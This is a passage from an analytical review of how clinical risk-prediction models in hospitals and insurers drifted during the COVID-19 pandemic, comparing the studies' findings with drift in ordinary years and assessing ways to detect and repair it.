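The changes inside the hospital seem to have mattered more than the loss of routine care. In the stored data, 116 features differed significantly between the two years, including 30 for locations within the hospital, where Michigan had opened new COVID-19 units. Staff were also taking more precautions against contagion. Ötles and colleagues suggest that, as a result, fewer patients caught the bacterium on the wards and a larger share of infected patients already carried it when admitted, which would make cases easier to predict. Five of the ten features about earlier hospital stays had also changed, so reduced routine care probably had some effect.

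The comparison year ended in June 2020 and includes the first wave, so the difference between the two columns of stored data does not cleanly separate normal from pandemic conditions. In a separate month-by-month comparison of 2019 with 2020, the AUC was generally higher during the pandemic, except in April, when there were few cases.

### Surgical patients in Munich

Two studies at a university hospital in Munich examined models that use only information from before an operation to predict whether a patient will die in the hospital afterward. Both exclude heart surgery. In the first, *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, Andonov, Ulm and colleagues (2023) trained boosted trees on patients from June 2014 to March 2020 and tested the models on later periods.

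| Period | Patients | Deaths | AUC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2014–March 2020 | 107,468 | 883 | 0.951 | 0.144 |
| April–May 2020 | 2,251 | 22 | 0.914 | 0.074 |
| June–September 2020 | 6,504 | 61 | 0.931 | 0.150 |
| October 2020–May 2021 | 12,112 | 125 | 0.944 | 0.177 |

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) is roughly the share of flagged patients who die, averaged over all possible thresholds. Random guessing gives an AUPR equal to the death rate, here about 0.01. The AUPR halved in the first wave and then recovered, while the AUC fell much less.

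However, the first wave had only 22 deaths, and the uncertainty range for the first-wave AUC, 0.871 to 0.957, includes the earlier value. Andonov and colleagues give a range of 0.064 to 0.086 for the AUPR, which looks too narrow for so few deaths. The firmest result is a rise in false alarms. At a fixed threshold, the model flagged 7.3% of survivors before the pandemic and 10.6% during the first wave. Its sensitivity was 72% before the pandemic and 77% during the wave, but there were too few deaths to establish a change.

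Postponed operations are the most likely cause. Elective cases fell from 72.6% to 66.8% of the total, emergencies rose from 18.0% to 22.8%, and more patients had serious illnesses. COVID-19 patients probably had little influence, since the study excluded anyone who had been in intensive care before their first operation. Unlike patients in Pennsylvania, these patients did not arrive with more data missing. White blood cell counts were missing for 23% of patients before the pandemic and 12% in the first wave. Hospitals test patients before operating, so those who reach the operating room have up-to-date results.

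The second study used the same first-wave patients. In *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024) used software to build 269 models of several types from data up to December 2019. Between January–March 2020 and April–May 2020, the models' mean AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.87 and their mean AUPR from 0.22 to 0.07, while the death rate stayed at about 1%.

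This shows that the decline was not limited to one type of model. But all 269 models were tested on the same 22 deaths, so their results are not independent. If those deaths happened to be unusually hard to predict, nearly all the models would do worse. Outcomes in the comparison period also seem to have been unusually easy to predict. On held-out patients from 2014 to 2019, the same models had a mean AUC of 0.90 and a mean AUPR of 0.12. The fall from those values to 0.87 and 0.07 is much smaller than the fall from the comparison period.

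Both groups also tried changing how they built their models. Kagerbauer and colleagues gave older records less weight, trained on only the last six months of 2019, or put all numbers on a common scale. None of these steps prevented the decline. Andonov and colleagues added first-wave data to the training set, and the resulting boosted trees had an AUPR of 0.052 in summer 2020, compared with 0.150 for the original model. They conclude that updating too early can do harm. But first-wave patients made up only about 2% of the new training data, and the reported sensitivity of 46.2% corresponds to 6 of 13 deaths, although 61 patients died that summer. The test seems to have covered only some of the patients, so it is weak evidence against updating.

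### Emergency admissions in Southampton

*Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* (Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that predicts whether an emergency patient at University Hospital Southampton in England will need a hospital bed. The model uses what staff know shortly after the patient arrives, such as age, main complaint, vital signs and conditions from earlier visits. Its AUC fell from 0.856 on 37,367 visits before the national lockdown of March 23, 2020, to 0.826 on 4,726 visits from then to the end of April.

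With this many visits, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* cites a review in which comparable models had AUCs from 0.81 to 0.93, so Southampton's model would have been within that range even during the lockdown.

Average precision, which is nearly the same measure as the AUPR, went up during the lockdown, but Duckworth and colleagues warn against taking this as an improvement. A much larger share of patients needed admission in that period, so more of the model's positive predictions would have been right even if it were no better at telling patients apart. When they set the model to catch 75% of admissions in both periods, it raised more false alarms during the lockdown among patients who went home.

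Reduced routine care and COVID-19 both changed the models' input data. Fewer people walked in, and fewer came with wounds, head injuries or limb problems. Patients like these are often easy to recognize as people who will go home. Having fewer of them can lower the AUC even if every predicted risk is still correct.

COVID-19 also changed what staff recorded. The record system had no category for the disease at first, so staff chose vague complaints such as "unwell adult" and noted low oxygen or chest pain in a separate field. They also measured vital signs in more patients, partly to assess the risk of COVID-19. The same entry could therefore mean something different than it had in the training data.

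Duckworth and colleagues tracked these changes with SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the features that contributed to it. Breathing rate became more important in March 2020 and less important after April, in line with the first wave of infections. How patients arrived stayed more important than before, which suggests a longer-lasting change in who came. SHAP values describe how a model uses its inputs but not whether those inputs still carry the same risk, and Duckworth and colleagues acknowledge that they could not formally detect such a change in P(Y|X). It is therefore unknown how much of the decline came from each cause.

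### The pattern across the models

| Model | Ranking of patients | Flags and false alarms | Likely main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, cancer | No marked decline | Fewer flags, lower sensitivity | Less testing, perhaps lower-risk patients |
| City of Hope, cancer | Brief dip | Not reported for the dip | Deferred and remote visits |
| Epic, sepsis | Not measured | 43% more alerts | COVID-19 and other severe illness |
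| Michigan, *C. difficile* | Little change | Lower share of flags correct | Hospital reorganization |
| Munich, surgery | Small decline, then recovery | More false alarms | Postponed operations |
| Southampton, admission | Small decline | More false alarms at equal sensitivity | Fewer minor cases and COVID-19 |

A drop in routine care can make a model miss patients or flag too many, depending on the setting. In the Pennsylvania clinics, patients still had appointments but their records contained less information, so the predicted risks fell. In the hospitals, the healthier patients stayed away and staff examined the rest on arrival, so the models received fuller records from sicker people and tended to raise more alarms.

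The AUC is a poor guide to what clinicians experienced, because they see only the patients who score above the threshold. In Pennsylvania, the share of visits classed as high-risk fell by about a fifth, with no marked decline in how well the model ranked patients. In Munich and Southampton, false alarms rose although the AUC fell by only 0.03 to 0.04.

Most of the evidence that missing routine care misled a model already in use comes from Pennsylvania. The hospital studies do not separate that effect from the effects of COVID-19 or of a change in who was admitted, and most come from a single hospital. Teams whose models kept working also had less reason to publish. Short comparisons do not show how much a model would have drifted in ordinary years. Longer studies have examined that drift in a Veterans Affairs risk score (*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*)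 and in hospital models for delirium, sepsis and kidney injury (*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*).

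## How did 2020 differ from drift in other years?

Far more outcomes shifted at once in 2020 than in earlier years. In the insurance claims that Ji and colleagues scanned, about 26% of the models tested were outdated in 2020, compared with about 5% from 2016 to 2019. Earlier changes could be just as abrupt, but those with a known cause came from something specific, such as a new laboratory formula or payment rule, and affected few outcomes. These changes also tended to be permanent, whereas much of the care interrupted in 2020 resumed within months.

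An ordinary year could be worse for a single model than 2020 was. When a Boston hospital changed its record system in 2008, models there lost far more accuracy than the models researchers followed through the pandemic.

### How many outcomes shifted each year

Ji and colleagues list the outcomes that shifted in each year but give no yearly rates. The rates below are the number of outcomes that shifted divided by the number tested. The number tested rises in 2018 because they could not test first diagnoses before then.

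| Year | All outcomes | Share shifted | Lab results | Diagnoses and procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 10 of 142 | 7% | 9 of 100 | 1 of 42 |
| 2017 | 6 of 142 | 4% | 6 of 100 | 0 of 42 |
| 2018 | 12 of 242 | 5% | 11 of 100 | 1 of 142 |
| 2019 | 8 of 242 | 3% | 6 of 100 | 2 of 142 |
| 2020 | 62 of 242 | 26% | 19 of 100 | 43 of 142 |

From 2016 to 2019, 36 of 768 tests found a shift, and 32 of those 36 concerned lab results. Without the lab results, the contrast with 2020 is much sharper, with shifts in 1% of tests (4 of 368) before 2020 and 30% (43 of 142) in 2020. For lab results alone, the rate rose from 8% to 19%.

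Lab outcomes shift fairly often in ordinary years, partly because laboratories change how they record results. Diagnoses and procedures hardly shifted until 2020, when patients stopped coming in for routine care. Of the 43 that shifted that year, 42 had not shifted in any earlier year tested. The exception was upper respiratory tract infection, which also shifted in 2018 and 2019. Ji and colleagues don't explain why, though the mix of circulating viruses varies from winter to winter.

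The true difference between 2020 and other years may be smaller than these figures suggest, because the models could use the calendar month as an input and the months of 2020 differed from one another more than usual. Some of the 43 shifts might disappear if patients were compared within the same month.

### A formula, a payment rule and a rise in nursing care

The laboratories' switch to a new kidney formula shows how a change in recording can make a correct medical prediction look wrong. A result below 60 corresponds to stage 3 kidney disease under both formulas, but each formula had its own codes, and four of the six outcomes based on those codes shifted in 2018.

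The 2017 models for the old formula correctly predicted low kidney function in some patients, but the laboratory then recorded the result under the new code, so the prediction counted as an error. The 2017 models for the new formula were trained only on data from laboratories that switched early, and they missed many cases in 2018. Once Ji and colleagues merged the six outcomes into one, the 2017 and 2018 models both had an AUC of about 0.91 on the 2018 data, so no new training data was needed to fix the problem.

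Ji and colleagues attribute the 2019 shift in inpatient consultations to a payment rule under which Medicare stopped paying for them in March 2018. Among members of the insurer's Medicare plans, the share with a consultation in the next three months fell from 1.3% in 2018 to 0.4% in 2019. Among other members, it stayed at 0.4%. This is good evidence that the payment rule caused the drop, because a general change in hospital care should have affected both groups.

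The timing fits this explanation less well. If doctors had stopped billing for consultations in March 2018, most of the fall should have appeared in that year's data. Doctors may have taken months to change how they billed.

The model had no feature for Medicare membership, but it had one for congestive heart failure, which was recorded in nearly 2% of rows for Medicare members and less than 0.1% of rows for others. Heart failure had therefore partly served as a proxy for Medicare membership. After the payment rule changed, the 2018 model predicted too many consultations for these patients. Its AUC on 2019 data was 0.741, compared with 0.760 for a new model.

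Ji and colleagues multiplied the predictions for patients with heart failure by 0.23, and those for patients with narrowed heart arteries by 0.33, to match the fall in consultations. Although the cause was known, this obvious repair failed, and the AUC dropped further, to 0.712. Adding a feature for Medicare membership to a retrained model would probably have helped more, since the rule depended on insurance rather than on the patient's heart condition.

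The cause of the third case is much less certain. In 2016, the share of rows followed by nursing care within three months rose from 0.35% to 0.89%. Among patients who had left a nursing facility in the past 30 days, it rose from 16% to 55%. Ji and colleagues suggest that financial penalties for readmissions led hospitals to send sicker patients to nursing facilities.

Recent discharges from those facilities appeared in 0.04% of rows in both years, though they should eventually have risen if hospitals had sent many more patients there. The penalties could still have changed which patients went, but a change in billing for nursing services would also fit the figures. The new model's advantage was small, with an AUC of 0.944 against 0.931.

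### Is drift in ordinary years gradual?

Several of the best-documented changes before 2020 were also abrupt, although researchers often contrast that year's sudden shock with gradual drift. New payment rules take effect on a set date, and a hospital can replace its record system within a short time.

The change in record systems at the Boston hospital is the most extreme example of drift before 2020. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) tested models on intensive care records from the decade up to 2012. AUC fell by as much as 0.29 for predicting death and 0.10 for predicting length of stay. During the first wave of the pandemic, AUC fell by only 0.03 in Southampton and about 0.04 in the first Munich study.

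Nestor and colleagues then grouped the raw entries into clinical concepts defined by experts, so that equivalent measurements could count as the same feature in both systems. The largest losses shrank to 0.06 and 0.03, which suggests that most of the loss came from how the systems labeled their data. The pandemic was different because many of the missing entries were for tests that nobody performed, so analysts couldn't recover them by matching equivalent codes.

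Cancer registries have had similar breaks. In *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023) simulated training a model each year on the data available so far and using it in all later years. Their longest-running data source was a US cancer registry covering 1975 to 2013, which they used to predict five-year survival. Performance jumped around 1988, when the registry introduced new fields for how far a cancer had spread. It dropped for several models around 2003, when the registry removed those fields.

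Zhou and colleagues found much steadier performance in two other datasets, one of 143,709 candidates for liver transplants from 2005 to 2017 and the other of intensive care patients from 2008 to 2019. The intensive care data give only a three-year range for each patient's admission, which could have hidden a sudden change. Still, the results suggest that a model can go years without losing much performance if neither the patients nor the way their data are recorded changes much.

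Abrupt changes can also add up to gradual drift. The main outcome based on the newer kidney formula shifted every year from 2016 to 2020. Each laboratory probably switched formulas in a single day, but they didn't all switch on the same day. An insurer that receives results from many laboratories would see the change spread over years, while a hospital with one laboratory would see it all at once.

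Some drift is slow, and it tends to affect calibration more than ranking. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) describes work by Davis and colleagues, who built models of hospital-acquired kidney injury from 2003 admissions to Veterans Affairs hospitals and followed them through 2012. The AUC stayed at roughly 0.75, but the models increasingly overestimated risk. The rate of kidney injury fell steadily from 7.7% to 6.2%, even though patients became older and more of them had a history of diabetes or cancer.

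The same paper gives a larger example from heart surgery, using EuroSCORE, a model that estimates a patient's risk of dying in the hospital after an operation. Across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, the model's average prediction rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The model predicted 1.4 times as many deaths as occurred at the start of the period and 2.7 times as many by the end. Surgeons were presumably operating on frailer patients with better results.

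The claims scan would miss most drift of this kind, because it uses AUC, which does not measure calibration, and compares each year only with the one before. A model that fell 0.005 further behind every year would never cross the 0.01 threshold, but it would be 0.02 behind after four years. The 5% rate for ordinary years therefore understates how much a model can deteriorate if nobody updates it for years.

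### A risk score for five million veterans

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses the Care Assessment Needs score to identify patients at risk of a hospital stay or death within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the score for over 5 million veterans each December from 2016 to 2020, then checked what had happened to them by the following March. The version in use for most of the study period is a logistic regression trained on 2016 records and deployed in January 2019.

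The score is a percentile, so flagging everyone at or above the 90th percentile always selects about 10% of patients. The table uses the study's yearly figures, and some rates in the last two columns are calculated from its counts.

| Scored in December | Had the outcome by March | Mean predicted risk | Flagged patients who had the outcome | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.8% | 3.7% | 18.3% | 48% |
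| 2017 | 3.9% | 3.8% | 18.7% | 48% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 18.4% | 47% |
| 2019 | 3.1% | 3.9% | 15.7% | 50% |
| 2020 | 3.0% | 3.7% | 14.3% | 48% |

Kolla and colleagues describe drift before the pandemic as minor and changes during the pandemic as pronounced. They compare 2016 with 2018 to measure gradual drift, and 2019 with 2020 to measure the pandemic's sudden effect. Neither comparison covers the largest drop in the table, which occurred between the December 2018 and December 2019 scores. The share of flagged patients who had the outcome fell by 2.7 percentage points over that year, and by only another 1.4 points over the next.

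The pandemic can't explain most of that first drop. The last scores of 2019 covered the 90 days up to about March 30, 2020, and only about 18 of those days came after the national emergency began on March 13. The outcome rate dropped by about 20% compared with the previous winter. To cause the whole drop, the emergency would have had to prevent nearly every hospital stay and death among these veterans for 18 days. If it had prevented half of them, it would explain about half of the drop.

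Something else must have lowered the recorded rate that winter. Kolla and colleagues mention better data quality, new diagnostic criteria and changes in the mix of patients among the general reasons an outcome rate can change, but they don't test which of these applied.

The falling outcome rate accounts for nearly all of the model's apparent decline. The VA flags the same share of patients every year, so if fewer patients have the outcome, fewer flagged patients will have it, even if the model ranks them equally well. Between the first and last rows of the table, the outcome rate and the share of flagged patients who had the outcome both fell by just over a fifth. Sensitivity was the same at the end as at the start, and the AUC was stable. The predictions had already become about 25% too high on average by March 2020.

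The pandemic's effect is much clearer in the model's inputs. Kolla and colleagues found no notable changes between 2016 and 2018. By December 2020, 19 inputs had changed markedly from their 2016 levels, including office visits, telehealth, hospital stays, blood tests and vital signs. Most of these changes occurred within the preceding year, and the researchers attribute most of them to the pandemic's effects on access to care and its delivery. Diagnoses and prescriptions barely changed, perhaps because most of the score's inputs cover a full year, whereas most features in the Philadelphia claims cover 30 days.

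These changes seem to have done little harm to how well the model ranked patients. Sensitivity fell by 2.2 points between the last two rows of the table, but it fell from its best level in the five years, and the drop may be chance. Kolla and colleagues also retrained the model on 2016 data without the inputs they suspected of causing drift, and it declined just as much, as we would expect if most of the decline came from the outcome rate.

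The decline still mattered because several VA offices use the score to track how many high-risk veterans receive palliative care. Among flagged veterans who had a palliative care visit, the share who survived the next 90 days without a hospital stay rose from 61% for the 2018 scores to 69% for the 2020 scores. The high-risk group had therefore become a less reliable basis for judging the quality of care.

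### Delirium, sepsis and kidney injury in two German hospitals

*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* reports less drift. Researchers from the software company Dedalus HealthCare and a German university hospital used stored records from two hospitals to test Dedalus models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury. At a community hospital in Nürtingen, the models were trained on records up to 2017 and tested on records from 2018 to 2021. At a heart and diabetes center in Bad Oeynhausen, they were trained on records from 2017 and 2018 and tested on records from 2019 to 2021.

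The AUC stayed between 0.90 and 0.98 for all six models, with no significant difference between any two years. Calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis in Nürtingen and slightly for sepsis in Bad Oeynhausen, but not for kidney injury. The researchers suggest that calibration held for kidney injury because they identified it from lab criteria, whereas the other two outcomes depended on discharge codes, which hospitals may apply differently over time.

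In Nürtingen, the share of hospital stays with an alert rose every year:

| Condition | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury | 22.4% | 22.6% | 23.5% | 26.6% |
| Delirium | 10.8% | 11.6% | 13.4% | 15.4% |
| Sepsis | 11.9% | 13.1% | 14.7% | 17.2% |

The share of patients with sepsis was 1.7% in both 2018 and 2021, so the extra sepsis alerts were nearly all false alarms. The increase in alerts began before the pandemic, and the researchers link it to the growing number of observations in each patient's record. Alert rates in Bad Oeynhausen were roughly flat, even though its records also grew. The researchers attribute no loss of performance to the pandemic and report no surge in alerts.

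Yearly figures could easily hide a short surge, though. In the 24 US hospitals that used Epic's sepsis model, the share of patients with an alert more than doubled within weeks. If the share in Nürtingen had doubled for six weeks and then returned to normal, the yearly figure would have risen by about 12%. Sepsis alerts there rose by 12% from 2019 to 2020, but they had also risen by 11% the year before, so the data can't show whether the 2020 rise came from a brief surge or the existing trend.

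The study was also unlikely to detect the effects of missed routine care. It evaluated the models at the end of each hospital stay, using everything staff had recorded by then. A patient who had skipped a year of checkups would still have had days of new blood tests, vital signs and notes. The stable AUC is reassuring for hospital models of this kind, but much weaker evidence about models that depend on outpatient histories.

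### Which changes reversed

Most changes in other years had no reason to reverse. Laboratories adopted the newer kidney formula to replace the old one, and the hospital in Boston did not go back to its previous record system. After a permanent change, a model trained on the new data should stay useful until something else changes.

In 2020, the direction of change reversed within months for many kinds of care, and so did some models' results. The surgical model in Munich regained most of its lost AUC without retraining, and the share of high-risk visits in Pennsylvania began to rise again. City of Hope's model also recovered, but its team had retrained it in the meantime.

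These results cover only the first year or so. The claims scan runs through the end of 2020, the VA study's outcomes through March 2021, and the German study through the end of 2021. Kolla and colleagues suggest studying recovery after the pandemic in future work. Recovery probably depends on a model's inputs. For a model that relies on blood tests, most of the missing data would have returned by 2021, while for one that relies on in-person visits, the data would still have included far more telemedicine than the training data did.

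A temporary change can also make models outdated twice, when it begins and when it ends. If colonoscopies return to normal, a model trained on 2020 data will be wrong about 2021, much as the 2019 model was wrong about 2020. The test Ji and colleagues used might therefore have found another large group of shifted outcomes in 2021 because care was recovering.

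## Could the shift have been detected and corrected at the time?

A hospital could have noticed the disruption within weeks by counting alerts, visits or missing tests. Learning whether a model had become less accurate usually took months, because the outcomes it predicted had to happen first. By the time a team had enough new outcomes to retrain a model, much of the missing care had resumed. In the claims data, a longer look-back period was the most effective repair, and a team could have built it from 2019 records alone.

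### The wait for outcomes

A team can't measure a model's accuracy until it knows what happened to the patients. Ji and colleagues' models predict events over the next three months. The first rows whose 30-day features fall entirely after the national emergency declaration of March 13, 2020, are dated May 1. The outcome window for those rows ran to the end of July, and some claims reach an insurer weeks later. The Pennsylvania cancer model predicts 180 days ahead, so nobody could fully check its April 2 scores until September 29. For a sepsis alert that predicts six hours ahead, the wait for outcomes is only hours.

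Rare outcomes add a second delay. In a 2023 preprint, *Diagnosing and remediating harmful data shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues point out that a hospital may need many months to see enough deaths to establish a change in performance. If a well-calibrated model predicts 100 deaths, chance alone can easily move the actual number by 20% in either direction. With 22 deaths, the number the Munich surgical team had for April and May 2020, chance can move it by about 40%. Only a very large system such as the VA, with millions of scored patients, avoids this problem.

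Ji and colleagues note that the simple before-and-after check could react faster than their own test because it doesn't require collecting enough data to train a new model. But neither can be run until the three-month outcome window closes, and the before-and-after check would still have missed colonoscopy.

### Monitors that need no outcomes

A team can monitor a model's inputs or predictions on the day a prediction is made, without waiting for patient outcomes. An input monitor compares recent features with those in the training data, and a score monitor compares recent predictions with earlier ones.

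The model that Ji and colleagues trained to tell 2019 rows from 2020 rows is an input monitor of this kind. They ran it years later, but an insurer could have run it in May 2020. Much simpler monitors would also have worked. In Pennsylvania, the share of visits with no preceding blood test rose and the share of high-risk visits fell, and a weekly chart of either would have shown the change. In the 24 hospitals with Epic's sepsis model, a daily count of alerts was enough to show that something had changed.

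However, an alarm doesn't show whether the predictions have become worse. In the preprint, Subasri and colleagues call any statistically significant difference between two groups of patients a "harmful" shift. Their test raised an alarm for patients aged 45 to 64, but the model's AUC did not fall for that group. With a dataset as large as the Philadelphia claims, an insurer would probably get an alarm in any year.

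These monitors can also give no warning when a model is failing. Veterans with the same recorded illnesses and frailty had a 25% higher death rate during the pandemic than before. A model that used only records from before March 2020 would have had normal-looking inputs and scores while underestimating the number of deaths.

An alarm is most useful when someone can trace it to a cause they can fix, as the Mayo Clinic's team did with its missing laboratory code. In April 2020 hospitals already knew the cause, and no software change could bring patients back to routine care. A monitor could have shown which features had changed and by how much, but a hospital would still have had to decide whether to trust the model's scores.

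### A mortality warning system in seven Toronto hospitals

The Toronto group went further than most by using the alarm to trigger an update of the model. Its published study, *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025), covers 143,049 patients on general medical wards from January 2010 to August 2020. Every 24 hours, the model uses 91 features, including lab tests, blood transfusions and imaging reports, to estimate a patient's risk of dying in the hospital within the next two weeks. The researchers trained it on data from 2010 to 2018, then simulated its use from March 2019 to August 2020 without showing its predictions to clinicians.

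The monitor works on the scores:

1. Run a model on a reference sample of earlier patients and keep its predicted probabilities.
2. Do the same for patients from the most recent 14 days.
3. Calculate how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy that compares whole distributions instead of averages.
4. Raise an alarm if chance is unlikely to explain the distance.
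5. Move the 14-day window forward by one day and repeat.

Subasri and colleagues chose this method after comparing several on artificial shifts, which they made by adding random noise to the features or swapping features. Neither resembles a sudden drop in testing, so another method might have suited 2020 better. The idea of testing scores also comes from research on label shift, which assumes that P(X|Y) stays the same. Without that assumption, the test can still detect that scores have changed, but the change no longer implies that the outcome has become more or less common.

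The results from before the pandemic are encouraging. At one hospital, the test detected changes in how often doctors ordered two blood tests, BNP (a sign of heart strain) and D-dimer (a sign of blood clots). The model's AUC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12 after these changes. There was no alarm when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test. A change in how often doctors ordered a test therefore affected this model more than a change in the test itself, which fits what Agniel and colleagues found in Boston.

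Subasri and colleagues found no shift when they compared the pandemic as a whole with earlier data, but with the 14-day window they found shifts in April 2020, during Ontario's first wave and lockdown. A hospital that compared only long periods could therefore have missed the disruption. But the wards also treated patients with COVID-19, so the April shifts may reflect these new patients, the absence of usual patients, or both.

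The short window also depended on having seven hospitals, which together averaged about 500 new patients every two weeks over the whole study. One hospital of average size would have had about 70, so it would have needed a longer window and received the alarm later.

### Did updating the Toronto model help?

Subasri and colleagues found that updating the model when an alarm was triggered gave better results than updating it at fixed intervals. They report that the best settings were to update every 120 days on the previous 60 days of data, with a strict alarm threshold. Training for too long on the new data made the model worse, because it fitted recent patients too closely and lost what it had learned from earlier ones. Updating only on patients whose outcomes the model had predicted correctly also gave worse results than updating on all patients.

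In the study, the updated model's reported AUC during the pandemic was 0.44 higher than that of a model left unchanged. That can't be right if the unchanged model was working at all. An AUC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model's would have been 0.56 at most. If the updated model had reached 0.87, the highest figure reported for any group of diagnoses, the unchanged one would have been at 0.43, worse than guessing. The 0.44 figure may be a misprint. The study is reasonable evidence that updating helped, but not of how much.

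The researchers also seem to have chosen the best settings using the same months for which they report results, which no hospital could have done in advance. An update triggered in mid-April would have used data going back to mid-February, about half of it from before the disruption. The hospital would not yet have known all the outcomes for patients admitted in the last two weeks of that period. The simulation ended in August 2020, so it shows little about how well the updated model would have performed once ordinary patients returned.

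### Four attempts to repair a headache model

Ji and colleagues tested whether a team could have repaired a model trained on 2019 data without any outcomes from 2020. They chose first diagnoses of headache because these were about equally common in both years, so label shift would not complicate the results. The goal was to match the performance of a model trained on 2020 data.

In the first attempt, the features recorded whether each item had appeared in the past 365 days instead of the past 30, so a patient who skipped care in April would still have the codes from the previous fall.

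The second used only drugs, demographics and the calendar month, because patients had kept filling prescriptions in 2020.

The third method filled in missing features. Ji and colleagues picked features that mattered in the 2019 model and had become less common. For each one, they trained a small model on 2019 data to predict whether it would be present, using the patient's past year of records. If a patient in 2020 lacked the feature, they replaced the zero with that probability. The weakness is that many of the zeros it replaces are correct. A patient who stayed home with migraines and a patient who has never had any both lack a recent migraine visit, and the method replaces the zero with a probability for both.

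The fourth, importance reweighting, is the standard remedy for covariate shift. It retrains the model on 2019 data but gives more weight to rows that resemble those from 2020. The weight for a row with features x is

w(x) = [n₂₀₁₉ · P(2020|x)] / [n₂₀₂₀ · (1 − P(2020|x))]

Here n is the number of rows in each year, and P(2020|x) is the probability that a row with features x comes from 2020, as estimated by a logistic regression trained to tell the two years apart. By Bayes' rule, this weight equals the frequency of x in 2020 divided by its frequency in 2019. If the years have equal numbers of rows, a row with a 60% chance of being from 2020 gets a weight of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and one with a 20% chance gets 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Training then minimizes the weighted average of the model's errors. Ji and colleagues limited the weights to between 0.01 and 10 so that a few unusual rows would not dominate,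 and 95% of the weights fell between 0.13 and 1.52.

The last column below is the difference between the two preceding ones, before rounding.

| Method | 2019 model on 2019 data | 2019 model on 2020 data | 2020 model on 2020 data | Gap in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 30-day features | 0.638 | 0.616 | 0.634 | 0.018 |
| 365-day features | 0.684 | 0.678 | 0.692 | 0.014 |
| Drugs, demographics and month | 0.598 | 0.581 | 0.606 | 0.025 |
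| Filling in missing features | 0.667 | 0.649 | 0.668 | 0.019 |
| Importance reweighting | – | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.023 |

Ji and colleagues conclude that none of these methods solved the problem, because every gap is still above their threshold of 0.01. They are right if the question is whether a 2019 model was still out of date. For a hospital, the more practical question would have been which of the available models would rank patients best in 2020.

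The 365-day model performed best, with an AUC of 0.678, even though its training data came only from 2019. The new 30-day model, which nobody could have had at the time, reached 0.634. Filling in missing features also did better than the new 30-day model, with an AUC of 0.649, probably because this method, like the 365-day model, uses a year of history.

Most of this advantage predated the pandemic, since the 365-day model's AUC was already 0.047 higher than the 30-day model's in 2019. The gap grew to 0.062 in 2020 because the 365-day model's AUC fell by only 0.007 between the two years, while the original 30-day model's fell by 0.022.

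The protection may not last, because a 365-day look-back contained less than three weeks of disrupted care on April 1, 2020, but more than eight months by December 1. The published AUCs combine all the months of 2020, so they do not show whether the model got worse as the year went on.

Importance reweighting did slightly worse than leaving the model alone. It assumes that patients with the same record have the same risk in both years, which was doubtful in 2020. For example, 2019 patients with a remote visit would tend to get high weights because remote visits became so common in 2020. The model would then learn more from these few patients, although they differed from the remote patients of 2020.

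These results cover only one outcome, which is hard to predict, and Ji and colleagues give no uncertainty ranges for them. The difference of 0.005 between reweighting and no repair could be due to chance. The 365-day model's advantage is much larger and is plausible because a year of records contains more information about a patient than a month of records.

### Removing the unstable features

Another idea is to drop any feature whose link to the outcome seems to change over time. Ji and colleagues tried this on their two examples from before the pandemic, inpatient consultations in 2019 and nursing care in 2016. They compared feature weights in models from adjacent years and kept only the features whose weights were clearly positive in both years or clearly negative in both. That left 42 features for consultations and 67 for nursing care.

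For consultations, the AUC fell from 0.741 with the old model to 0.705 with the reduced one, and for nursing care it fell from 0.931 to 0.886. Both drops were larger than those caused by the shift itself, which were 0.019 and 0.012. Removing the unstable features discarded information that was still useful for prediction. The drugs-only headache model had the same problem. Kolla and colleagues also removed suspect inputs from the VA's risk score, but this did not prevent its decline.

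### Do any methods hold up better over time?

Before the pandemic, researchers had tested ways to repair models mainly on slower or more specific kinds of drift. The 2021 review by Guo and colleagues found 15 studies in clinical medicine that had tried to preserve a model's performance. Its search ended in January 2021, and it does not list the pandemic among the causes of drift.

Seven of the studies recalibrated the old model. The simplest forms of recalibration shift all the predicted risks up or down, and some also rescale them with a slope. Recalibration restored calibration in all seven. It often did not improve the AUC, as expected, because it keeps the patients in the same order. Twelve studies refitted the model on newer data. This improved calibration too, but often no more than recalibration did. Refitting improved ranking in Boston, where a new record system had changed what the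 features meant.

Methods that try to make a model robust in advance have a poor record. Domain generalization trains a model on several past periods and favors patterns that hold in all of them. Domain adaptation also uses features from the new period, but not outcomes. In *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* (2023), Guo, Steinberg and colleagues say their own earlier test of both approaches had "little to no success". The records in that test came from the Boston hospital and ended in 2019, before the pandemic.

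The same 2023 paper reports better results for pretraining. The researchers trained a large model on the records of up to 1.8 million patients at Stanford. The model reads a patient's history day by day and predicts the next day's codes. This training requires no labels for the outcome of interest. The model condenses each patient's history into 800 numbers, which an ordinary logistic regression uses to predict death in the hospital, a stay of a week or more, admission to intensive care, or readmission within 30 days. For comparison, the researchers trained logistic regressions directly on the recorded codes and test results.

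Models with and without pretraining learned from admissions in 2009 to 2012 and then made predictions for later years. For long stays, the AUC fell by an average of 1.3% with pretraining and 4.5% without. For intensive care in 2017 to 2021, it fell by 3.3% and 8.0%. For readmission, it fell more with pretraining (7.3%) than without (4.4%). Calibration was sometimes better and sometimes worse.

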